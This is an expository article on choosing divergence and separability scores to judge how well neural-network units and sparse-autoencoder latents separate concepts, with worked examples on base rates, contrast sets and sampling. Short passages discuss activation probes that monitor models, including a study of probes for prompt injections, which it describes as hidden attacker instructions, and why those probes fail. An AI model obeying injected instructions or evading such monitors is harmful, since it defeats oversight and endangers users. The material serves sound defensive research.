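# Choosing a divergence measure to score how well a model's internal units separate concepts

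## Activations, concepts and what a separability score measures

A separability score measures how differently one part of a neural network responds to inputs with and without a given concept. Researchers use these scores to find the parts of a network that track a concept, to compare networks, and to check whether a method for breaking a network into parts has produced ones that people can understand. Neuroscientists apply similar scores to brain cells. Many of the scores are divergences, which are functions that take two probability distributions and return zero if they are identical and a larger number the more they differ.

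The scores do not always agree. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared a range of them on the same image-recognition networks, mainly AlexNet, because earlier papers had each used a different measure and reached different conclusions about what single units do. Much of that disagreement arises because the scores measure different things under similar names.

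### Units, activations and labels

A neural network receives an input, such as an image or a passage of text, as a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new list from the one it receives, and the last layer's list is the output. A neuron is one position in one of these lists, and its activation is the number at that position for a particular input. Running a thousand inputs through the network therefore gives a thousand activations for each neuron.

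*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that gives a single number for each input. The simplest example is a neuron. A channel of an image network also counts, as does a direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons with the same weights for every input. The definition excludes larger components such as attention heads, which output a list of numbers.

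It also takes in the latents of a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of the first. Its encoder turns the layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, the latents, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero for any one input. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few latents that are active:

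$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here x is the layer's list of activations, f_i(x) is the activation of latent i (never negative), d_i is that latent's fixed direction, and b is a constant. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders of this kind on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoder they studied most closely has 4,096 latents.

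The other ingredient is the concept: a labelled property of the input, or of a single token (a word or piece of a word) or image region. It may be present or absent, or it may have several classes, such as noun, verb and adjective. The labels can come from an annotated dataset, from crowd workers, from another model, or from inputs that someone generated to order. Put the labels beside the activations and the result is a table with one row per input. Every score starts from a table like this one, which follows an example that Oikarinen and colleagues use, a neuron that is on for pets:

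| Input image | Activation | "Dog" | "Pet" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| monkey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| flamingo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that evaluation procedures from 19 studies all reduce to a function of one column of activations and one column of labels. In one of these procedures, people look at the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether a description fits them. In another, a language model reads a description of a neuron and guesses its activations. The evaluations differ in four respects: the function, the source of the labels, what is labelled (whole input, token or pixel) and the choice of inputs. Even with a well-chosen function, a poor choice in any of the other three can make the score unreliable.

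### Distributions, thresholds, precision and recall

A column of activations alone is uninformative about a concept, because a unit that averages 3 on Arabic text may average 3 on everything. The next step is therefore to split the rows by label into inputs with the concept and inputs without it, which form the contrast set. The unit's activations in each group form a conditional distribution, which is the distribution of the activation given that the input has, or lacks, the concept. P is the distribution for inputs with the concept, and Q is the distribution for the contrast set.

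If activations vary continuously, each distribution can be described by a density, p(x) for P and q(x) for Q. The area under the density curve over any range of values is the share of activations in that range. The density can't be observed directly, so researchers usually approximate it with a histogram, which divides the range of values into bins and counts the activations in each. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) splits each neuron's activations by the language of the text. It sampled 100,000 tokens per language and sorted the activations into 400 bins covering three standard deviations on either side of the neuron's mean. (The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean.) If a unit takes only a few values, a list of those values and their probabilities describes its distribution completely.

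Precision and recall summarise the same table more crudely, by treating the unit as "on" when its activation is above a chosen threshold and "off" when it is below. Precision is the share of above-threshold activations that come from inputs with the concept, and recall is the share of inputs with the concept that turn the unit on. For the label "pet", the neuron in the table has perfect precision and recall. For "dog", recall is perfect but precision falls to two thirds, because the cat also turns the neuron on. For "animal", precision is perfect and recall is one half. A score that compares P with Q cannot be computed for "animal", because all six images show animals and there is no contrast set.

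The definitions above treat the activation as the prediction and the label as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues do the reverse, so the names "precision" and "recall" are swapped in their work. Both conventions are defensible, but a reader who compares figures across papers has to check which one each paper uses.

One of Bricken and colleagues' latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The share of Arabic tokens rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5, so a precision figure for this latent means little without its threshold. Its recall is weaker. In the samples the researchers inspected, the latent did not activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent activated instead.

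Recall is easier to neglect than precision, because people usually study a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it, and those inputs contain none of its misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model fifteen texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that scored high on interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the generated texts were close enough to the originals, human judges rated 62 that had failed to activate their latent, without knowing which texts those were. They called 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. So most of these failures look like real misses by the latent.

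### Three fields with the same table

Neuroscientists studied this question first. Recording how single neurons respond to a relevant set of stimuli has been their standard first step for about a century, according to the history in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), and several Nobel Prizes have rewarded such work. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* recounts a famous case in which a neuron in a patient's temporal lobe fired to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 other pictures. Researchers call such a cell a concept cell if it also responds to the written or spoken name. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 epilepsy patients. They counted a response only when the spike count for one picture stood out from the counts for the others and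 a statistical test found a rise over the baseline before the picture appeared. Of the 1,415 units, 339 responded to at least one picture and 314 to exactly one, and 86 of the 314 also responded to the written name. Neuroscientists have become less sure that a good representation needs single-neuron selectivity, and much of their attention has moved to whole populations of neurons.

Machine-learning researchers who work on disentanglement start from the data and assume that a few independent factors generate each input. In an example from *Representation Learning* (2012), an image comes from the light sources, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces. A good representation would separate these factors while discarding as little information as is practical. Ideally, each factor would have its own single dimension in the network's internal code. *Measuring Disentanglement*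 (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field's scores for whole representations, divides this ideal into three properties. A code is modular if each part of it reflects only one factor, compact if each factor occupies as few dimensions as possible, and explicit if the factors can be recovered from it. The value of compactness is disputed. An angle stored as one number jumps from 2π back to 0 after a full turn, while its sine and cosine change continuously, so two dimensions represent it better than one. Real factors are also not always independent. For example, in a set of fruit photographs, colour depends on the type of fruit.

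Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, came to this question by inspecting neurons by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this history to researchers who found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or the length of a line. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this and recover monosemantic units, which each represent one concept. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon mixed selectivity, and *Multilevel Interpretability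 Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the parallel. Anthropic used sparse-autoencoder latents, among other tools, to assess the alignment of its model Claude Opus 4.6, and an auditor who interprets such a latent needs to know which concepts it separates.

### Four questions that the scores answer differently

**Do the two distributions differ at all?** Any difference counts here, whether in the average, the spread, the shape or the rare extremes. If P and Q are identical, the activation carries no information about the concept. On/off counts and averages can both miss differences. Earlier methods for finding language-specific neurons recorded only how often a neuron's activation is positive in each language. Yet 63 to 72% of the neurons that *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* picks out for English have a negative average on English text, and a count of positive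 activations misses them. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about overlap in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They listed the 80 neurons of a language model, Gemma-2-2B, with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech, and about 38% of the listed neurons appeared on all four lists. A shared neuron may still separate the parts of speech, for example by giving values in one range for nouns and in another for verbs, but only the full distributions would show this.

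Some separability scores depend on how far apart the two distributions are in units of activation. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten leaves the distributions exactly as distinguishable but makes the gap between them ten times as wide. Scale-free scores ignore this change, so the choice of score affects which units rank highest. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaced its own measure with other scale-free ones, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it selected nearly the same neurons. With the Wasserstein distance, which is in activation units, it selected different ones. One reason to take size into account is that larger activations can have larger effects. Bricken and colleagues point out that in their one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling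 step. They think the same broadly holds in larger models, though they concede that the argument there is not conclusive.

**How well can the concept be predicted from the activation?** If P and Q overlap almost everywhere, guessing the label from the activation alone is barely more accurate than chance, even when a researcher has enough data to be certain that the two distributions differ. The answer also depends on the base rate, the share of inputs in which the concept is present, because when a concept is rare, more inputs lack it and could produce false alarms.

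**Does the unit respond to this concept only?** A unit may be an excellent indicator of one concept and still respond to others, and a unit that responds weakly to everything may carry a good deal of information in total. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, made units in image classifiers less selective but more informative. Selectivity was measured by comparing a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on the rest. Informativeness was measured by the mutual information between the units and the class labels, which is how much the activation tells us about the class. Whether batch normalisation made the units better at separating classes therefore depends on which score is used.

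The claim that a unit responds "only" to one concept is also limited to the inputs that someone tested. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to a picture of Aniston beside Brad Pitt. Niediek and colleagues note that any of their silent units might have been a concept cell for a picture they didn't show. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe an equivalent problem in language models. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in ten thousand. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so an evaluation on that sample cannot reveal that the latent has two meanings. They add that the result depends on how finely the concepts are divided. A unit for "pets" counts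 as responding to one concept if the label set has a column for pets, but to two if it has separate columns for dogs and cats.

### Four test units

The table gives the exact distributions of four invented units that illustrate these differences. "Normal" means the bell curve, and a standard normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Unit | With the concept (P) | Without the concept (Q) |
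|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on 60% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 1 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest |
| B | normal, mean 0.2, standard deviation 1 | standard normal |
| C | standard normal on 99% of inputs; normal, mean 20, standard deviation 1 on the other 1% | standard normal |
| D | −1 or +1, with equal chance | always 0 |

Unit A is on for six in ten concept inputs and off for almost all inputs outside the concept. Quite a few of the latents that Tian and colleagues tested were easy for people to interpret but missed at least four in ten of their concept inputs.

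Unit B is an ordinary neuron whose two bell curves almost coincide, because the concept raises its average activation by only a fifth of a standard deviation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found roughly bell-shaped activations for each concept in language models. Concepts overlapped little in the most salient neurons and a great deal in the least salient, which B resembles.

On 99 out of 100 concept inputs, unit C behaves exactly as it does without the concept. On the remaining one, it gives a value around 20, which the contrast inputs almost never approach. This could happen when the label is broader than what the unit detects. For example, the label might be "harmful request" while the unit fires on only one rare kind of harmful request. For an auditor, C is nearly worthless for catching most harmful requests but the most valuable unit in the layer for catching that one kind.

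Unit D moves away from zero whenever the concept is present, but it goes up and down equally often, so its average is 0 both with and without the concept. For example, the concept might be "expresses an opinion", with D going up for praise and down for complaint. No value of D occurs both with and without the concept, but a threshold at zero would catch only the praise.

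## Fixing the contrast set and the base rate

The distributions P and Q were given for the four test units. For a real unit, they depend on choices made before computing anything: who labels the inputs, how much of the input each label covers, which inputs form the contrast set, and how many inputs come from each group.

### Labels and granularity

When a concept is rare, even a modest error rate can mean that most images labeled with it don't contain it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared crowd workers' answers with a dataset's own labels and found that the workers were wrong 13% of the time. Suppose one image in 100 shows a lizard, and errors are equally likely on images with and without lizards. Out of 10,000 images, one worker would correctly mark 87 of the 100 lizards and wrongly mark 1,287 images without one.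 About 94% of the "lizard" group would then contain no lizard, and even a perfect lizard unit would get a poor score.

Having more workers rate each image helps, but a simple majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. The same study starts from a low prior probability, such as 1%, and updates it with each vote. With that prior and a 13% error rate, three "yes" votes out of three raise the probability only to 75%. This method needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

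Language models are cheaper labellers, but their labels can depend on which model is used. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise high-stakes conversations. On one test set, where the line between high and low stakes is especially unclear, the two best classifiers were based on the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. The paper suggests that language models may differ in where they draw this line. If so, a high score on that test set partly reflects agreement between models about what counts as high-stakes.

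Generated inputs use their prompts as labels, but an image generated from the prompt "park" may well contain an unlabelled dog. In their comparison of evaluation methods, Oikarinen and colleagues warn that such labels are always incomplete, which favours concepts that are too narrow.

The next choice is granularity, or how much text each label covers. EleutherAI describes a latent that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Token labels can separate this use of "stop" from others. Studies that use one label per text must first reduce each text's token activations to a single number, and their methods vary. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for autoencoder latents, averages the three highest activations.

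The choice between texts and tokens also changes the numbers that go into a score. If a concept occurs on one token in every tenth text, and each text has 500 tokens, the base rate is 10% by text but 1 in 5,000 by token. The false-alarm rate changes too. Unit A is on for 1% of contrast inputs. If those inputs are tokens and the false alarms are independent, the unit will turn on at least once in 63% of the 100-token texts that lack the concept.

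### Random inputs or near misses

A random sample of other inputs is the easiest contrast set to collect, but *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) explains why it can mislead. Suppose a unit detects golden retrievers and someone proposes "pembroke", a breed of corgi, as its concept. If the contrast set contains only animals other than dogs, the unit will barely activate on any of them, so both the right and the wrong concept can score well. A contrast set with other dog breeds would distinguish the two concepts.

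To see the size of the effect, suppose unit A is really a dog unit, on for 60% of dogs of any breed and for nothing else, and someone is testing whether it detects golden retrievers. If one contrast image in 60 shows another dog, the unit is on for 1% of the contrast set, as in the earlier table of test units. The last column below gives the ROC area, which is the chance that a random concept input activates the unit more than a random contrast input does, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation.

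| Other dogs in the contrast set | Contrast inputs that turn the unit on | Precision with equal classes | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 100% | 0.800 |
| 1 in 60 | 1% | 98% | 0.795 |
| half | 30% | 67% | 0.650 |
| all | 60% | 50% | 0.500 |

In the bottom row, P and Q are identical, so every divergence between them is zero as well. The unit is the same in all four rows, so a separability score depends on both the concept and the contrast set, and readers can't interpret it without knowing what the contrast set was.

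Real classifiers have the same problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes that look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. In the standard data, the harmless examples differ from the attacks in their position in the conversation or in what the agent has just read, so a probe can succeed without detecting the injection. The study built "clean twins" for attacks, with the same position and material but no injection. A standard probe flagged 80% of the clean twins in one group of tests and 70% in another. Adding clean twins to the training data of the study's own classifier reduced the share of twins it flagged from 59% to 17% and from 39% to 6%.

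Near misses hurt scores that depend on a threshold more than scores that depend on ranking. The standard probe that flagged 80% of the twins still had a ROC area of 0.87 against them, because it usually gave the real attack a higher value than its twin. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, latents chosen by a human expert responded at least slightly to 61% of the hard negatives, yet their ROC area against those negatives was 0.99. These latents rank texts almost perfectly, but treating every non-zero activation as a detection produces many false alarms.

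A contrast set's difficulty is also hard to judge by looking. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tested image-caption matching models, not their internal units. On one benchmark, the right answer beat handcrafted wrong answers 79 to 91% of the time, but beat wrong answers mined from a large collection only 63 to 74% of the time. On another benchmark, SugarCrepe, the handcrafted wrong answers were harder than the mined ones.

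Matched sets tend to be small and rigidly structured, so almost any direction in activation space may separate them by chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) checked for this by scoring random directions on its matched controls. At one layer, 95% of them had ROC areas between 0.09 and 0.91. A probe with a ROC area of 0.9 on that set would fall within the range of random directions, so results on near misses need to be reported with this baseline.

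The right contrast set depends on the claim being tested. Near misses, such as other dog breeds, test whether a unit detects golden retrievers specifically or dogs in general. Ordinary inputs, sampled at their natural frequencies, show how often the unit would raise a false alarm in use. An auditor usually needs both and should report the two results separately.

### The base rate

The second half of the comparison is how common the concept is. Let π be the base rate, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of contrast inputs that turn the unit on. Bayes' rule gives the precision:

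$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

For unit A, r is 0.6 and f is 0.01. If half of the inputs contain the concept, precision is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.005), or about 98%. If only 1 input in 1,000 contains it, then out of a million inputs, 1,000 have the concept and 600 of them turn the unit on. The other 999,000 produce 9,990 false alarms. Only 600 of the 10,590 activations are correct, so precision falls to about 5.7%, even though neither conditional distribution has changed.

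| Base rate | Precision | Accuracy | Correlation with the label | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 79.5% | 0.64 | 0.795 |
| 1 in 10 | 87% | 95.1% | 0.70 | 0.795 |
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 98.6% | 0.47 | 0.795 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.7% | 99.0% | 0.18 | 0.795 |

Accuracy, the share of all inputs the unit classifies correctly, rises while precision falls sharply. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, accuracy reaches 99.0%, but a unit that never turned on would reach 99.9%.

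Precision depends on the ratio r/f. Unit A is 60 times more likely to be on when the concept is present than when it is absent, so an activation multiplies the odds of the concept by 60. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio would have to be 999 for even half of the unit's activations to be correct. Real units can do much better than A. The precision and base rate given earlier for the Arabic latent imply a ratio of about 3,300.

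Recall, the false-alarm rate, the difference between the two group averages and the ROC area depend only on P and Q. So do the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the equally weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compare the two densities, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far activations would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A researcher can therefore compare common and rare concepts, or use a balanced test set, without changing what these scores measure. The danger is that the scores don't show what share of a unit's activations are false alarms. Unit A's ROC area is 0.795 whether nearly all or almost none of its activations are correct. Oikarinen and colleagues traced most of the failures in their tests of evaluation scores to rare concepts.

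Precision, accuracy, correlation, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and mutual information also depend on the base rate. On a natural sample, they describe how the unit would perform in use. In a balanced sample, half the inputs contain the concept, so precision for a rare concept will be far too high. Comparing units for different concepts on these measures mixes how well each unit detects its concept with how common that concept is. If two units detect their concepts equally well, the one with the more common concept will usually have higher precision.

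A balanced test set is still useful because it contains enough concept inputs to measure recall. We can measure r and f separately, then compute precision for the base rate expected in use. This works only if the contrast inputs resemble those the unit will receive in use. Measuring the false-alarm rate on near misses would underestimate precision, and measuring it on easy inputs would overestimate it.

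Low precision may be acceptable if a second stage checks the flags. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* suggests that false-alarm rates of 20 to 40% could be reasonable for a probe that only flags conversations internally. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 20%, at most one flag in 200 would be correct. The second stage would then have to process about a fifth of all traffic to find very few real cases.

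Balancing the training data is a separate matter, and it can waste information. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 spam emails with either an equal number of ordinary emails or many more. For the best probes, the extra ordinary emails raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the advantage disappeared.

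### Top-and-random sampling

When a unit rarely activates, most of the effort of labelling a natural sample goes to inputs that don't activate it. A common shortcut is top-and-random sampling, which takes half of the test inputs from those that activate the unit most strongly and draws the other half at random. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used it to score GPT-4's explanations of neurons in a smaller model, GPT-2 XL. Bricken and colleagues used it for autoencoder latents.

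A balanced sample selects inputs by their label, which changes the base rate but not P and Q. Top-and-random sampling selects them by their activation, which does change P and Q. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. For unit A at a base rate of 1 in 100, the unit is on for all of the top 25, and on average 9.4 of them have the concept. The random 25 add only about 0.25 concept inputs on average. The combined sample gives the correct precision, 38%, but it raises the unit's apparent recall from 60% to 99% and its apparent false-alarm rate from 1% to 39%.

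The procedure mainly hides misses, so it favours descriptions that are too broad. Suppose someone describes EleutherAI's latent as responding to "stop". Every strong activation falls on that word. The counterexamples are uses of "stop" without "don't" or "won't", which a small random sample of text will rarely contain.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared uniform sampling with top-and-random sampling by doubling the number of concept labels and placing the extra ones on random inputs. A good score should fall, because the label now covers many inputs that do not activate the unit. With uniform sampling, the correlation between activation and label fell for 99.9% of the neurons in their experiments. With top-and-random sampling, it fell for only 60%, because a small random sample often misses the wrong labels. If the concept covers 1% of inputs, doubling the labels mislabels about another 1%,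 and 78% of random samples of 25 will contain none of those inputs.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested Bills and colleagues' explanations by checking whether each neuron activates on all texts about its supposed concept and on no others. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates. OpenAI, which published the original work, had cautioned that high-scoring explanations might fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

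Oversampling strong activations is fine if the calculation corrects for it. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues favoured images with a strong activation and a high chance of containing the concept, as estimated by SigLIP, an inexpensive image-and-text model, but left every image some chance of selection. They then weighted each sampled image by p/q, where p is its probability under uniform sampling and q its actual probability of selection. They needed about 30 times fewer labels than with uniform sampling for a similar error. SigLIP's estimates help because they also bring in images that probably contain the concept but don't activate the unit, which top-and-random sampling misses.

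### Scoring units without labels

When nobody has labels, or even a candidate concept, there is no P and no Q. Researchers can still ask whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble one another. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do this with a second network, an image encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Their MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the unit strongly:

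$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} w_n w_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} w_n w_m}$$

Here w_n is the unit's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s_nm is the cosine similarity between the encodings of images n and m, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) gives the formula in this form. The original paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which would push the score of any rarely active unit towards zero.

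Pach and colleagues tested the score on ImageNet photographs, using autoencoders trained on the image-and-text models CLIP and SigLIP. They showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such pairs, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time, but only 56% when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart. People saw only these top images, so the comparison gives little evidence about a unit's weaker activations.

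The score depends heavily on the encoder. A unit that responded equally to every image would get the average similarity of all pairs, and some encoders give any two images a fairly high similarity. CLIP's ordinary neurons average 0.01 when the encoder is DINOv2 and 0.48 when it is a version of CLIP. A score of 0.5 could therefore be far above the average for ordinary neurons or barely above it. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), which applies the score to text as well as images, uses a different encoder, MetaCLIP, so its scores are not comparable with either of these.

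In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (July 2026), Filus and Pokuciński published a score that needs no outside encoder. They count a latent as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average in the training data, and they represent each image by its set of active latents. To score one latent, they sample up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it. For each pair, they divide the number of latents active on both images by the number active on at least one, then average the results across pairs. They call this the Tversky score, after the psychologist whose theory of similarity it follows.

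They tested the Tversky score on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 18 autoencoders for each of three models: DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2. For DINOv3, whose encodings of different images are the least alike, it ranked latents much as the MonoSemanticity score did (correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases). For CLIP the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. They also deleted the latents that mattered most to a probe for a given class and measured how much the probe's accuracy on that class dropped. With four latents deleted, the average Tversky score of a CLIP autoencoder predicted the drop better than the MonoSemanticity score did (correlations of 0.86 and 0.65). For DINOv3 the MonoSemanticity score was slightly better.

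The Tversky score depends on the other latents in the same autoencoder. If many of them turn on together for reasons unrelated to the concept, the overlap is high. Filus and Pokuciński recommend checking the variance of the activating images' encodings to catch such cases. They treat latents as stand-ins for concepts.

Neither score can establish that a unit separates a named concept. Both use only inputs that activate the unit, so they do not measure how often it misses the concept. A latent that fires only on two near-identical photographs of a golden retriever would have a MonoSemanticity score close to 1 and almost no recall for golden retrievers. The images may also share something other than the concept a viewer has in mind, such as grass. Conversely, a perfect detector of red objects could score badly because red objects have little else in common.

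Jacquier and colleagues measured both coherence and labels on the same autoencoders. For each latent, they found the ImageNet class that activates it most often and computed that class's share of all the activating images. In standard autoencoders with 32 active latents per image, CLIP's latents had an average MonoSemanticity score of 0.498 and an average class share of 22%, while an image classifier's latents had a lower score, 0.346, but a higher class share, 24%. Some of the low class shares are harmless, because ImageNet has 1,000 narrow classes and a good "dog" latent would respond to dozens of them. But the more coherent set of latents matched the named classes less well. Each model served as its own encoder, which probably explains part of CLIP's higher score.

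Tian and colleagues' test for misses can fill one of these gaps without a named concept. They avoided written descriptions because if a latent fails on inputs generated from a description, either the latent or the description could be at fault.

Testing whether a unit detects a concept still requires choosing the concept and a contrast set, and Hoang and colleagues automate both. A model that reads images proposes a concept from the images that activate the unit most strongly. A language model then lists five sibling concepts, and an image generator produces 50 images of the concept and 50 of its siblings. The score is the share of concept-sibling image pairs in which the concept image activates the unit more. One unit scored 0.984 for "nfl team merchandise" against contrasts such as tennis team merchandise. But the siblings need checking by hand. For "lines", the language model may suggest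 "rectangles", which are made of lines.

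## Kullback–Leibler divergence and rare extreme activations

An activation is evidence for the concept if it is more common among concept inputs than in the contrast set. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) gives the strength of that evidence. For unit A, the ratio is 60 when the unit is on. A logarithm to base 2 converts the ratio to bits, and each bit doubles the odds of the concept. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of bits per concept input:

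$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Unit A turns on for 60% of concept inputs and 1% of other inputs, so when it is on, it gives log₂(0.60/0.01) = 5.9 bits of evidence for the concept. When it is off, it gives log₂(0.99/0.40) = 1.3 bits of evidence against the concept. The divergence is the average evidence over concept inputs, 0.6 × 5.9 − 0.4 × 1.3 = 3.02 bits. For continuous activations, an integral over the densities replaces the sum.

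### Direction and infinite values

Swapping P and Q gives a different number, because the average then runs over contrast inputs and measures the evidence against the concept.

| Unit | Difference in means | KL from concept to contrast (bits) | KL from contrast to concept (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 3.02 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.80 | 0.0145 |
| D | 0 | infinite | infinite |

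Units B and C have the same difference in means, but KL from concept to contrast is about 97 times higher for C. Nearly all of C's score comes from the 1% of concept inputs with activations around 20. A standard normal distribution almost never produces such a value, so each of these inputs supplies about 282 bits of evidence for the concept, and together they add about 2.8 bits to the score (1% of 282). KL from contrast to concept is half as large for C as for B, because contrast inputs almost never reach 20 and an ordinary activation is only very weak evidence against the concept.

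The score depends on the tail's distance as well as its size. C's score would be 0.64 bits if its rare activations were around 10, and 11.5 bits if they were around 40. But a threshold halfway to the tail would catch the same 1% of concept inputs in every case, with almost no false alarms.

KL is infinite if some concept inputs produce a value that the contrast set never produces, because the ratio then has a zero in the denominator. This is why D's score is infinite, but a mediocre unit can also have an infinite score. For example, the earlier dog unit, tested as a detector of golden retrievers, has a KL of 3.02 bits if 1 contrast image in 60 shows another dog. Without those images, its KL is infinite, while its ROC area barely changes. Sparse-autoencoder latents are especially prone to this problem because they are exactly zero on most inputs.

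### f-divergences and their base rates

KL belongs to a family of scores called f-divergences, which all average some function of the same ratio:

$$I_f(P,Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)$$

The function f must be convex (curving upwards or straight), and it must be zero at 1 so that identical distributions score zero. For KL, f(t) = t log t. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, is also an f-divergence. Rescaling the activations doesn't change the density ratios, so all f-divergences are scale-free. The ROC area is also scale-free, but Reid and Williamson show that no choice of f produces it.

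Total variation is the simplest member of the family to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of activation values. For an on/off unit with more hits than false alarms, it equals recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0.59 for A, 0.08 for B, 0.01 for C and 1 for D. B's total variation is therefore eight times C's, whereas C's KL divergence is 97 times B's.

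A result in Reid and Williamson (2011), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, which builds on earlier work in statistics, explains the disagreement. Suppose someone must guess whether the concept is present, and its base rate is π. Without the activation, the best strategy is always to give the more common answer, which is wrong with probability π or 1 − π, whichever is smaller. With the activation, the best strategy is to pick the more probable answer for each value. The gain G(π) is the resulting drop in the error rate:

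$$G(\pi) = \min(\pi, 1-\pi) - \sum_x \min\big(\pi P(x),\, (1-\pi) Q(x)\big)$$

At a base rate of one half, unit A reduces the error rate from 50% to 20.5%, a gain of 29.5 percentage points. At base rates below 1 in 61, its gain is zero because an activation multiplies the odds that the concept is present by only 60, so "absent" remains the better guess even when the unit is on.

Every f-divergence is a weighted sum of these gains over all possible base rates, and Reid and Williamson give the weight γ(π) in terms of the second derivative of f:

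$$I_f(P,Q) = \int_0^1 G(\pi)\,\gamma(\pi)\,d\pi, \qquad \gamma(\pi) = \frac{1}{\pi^3}\, f''\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)$$

With natural logarithms, the KL function t ln t has second derivative 1/t. Substituting t = (1 − π)/π gives π/(1 − π), and dividing by π³ gives the weight in the table. Dividing the final score by ln 2 converts it to bits. For JS, the second derivative is 1/(2t(t + 1)), and the same substitution gives π²/(2(1 − π)). Total variation has f(t) = |t − 1|/2, which is straight except for a kink at t = 1, where π = 1/2, so every other base rate has zero weight.

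| Score | Weight on the gain at base rate π |
|---|---|
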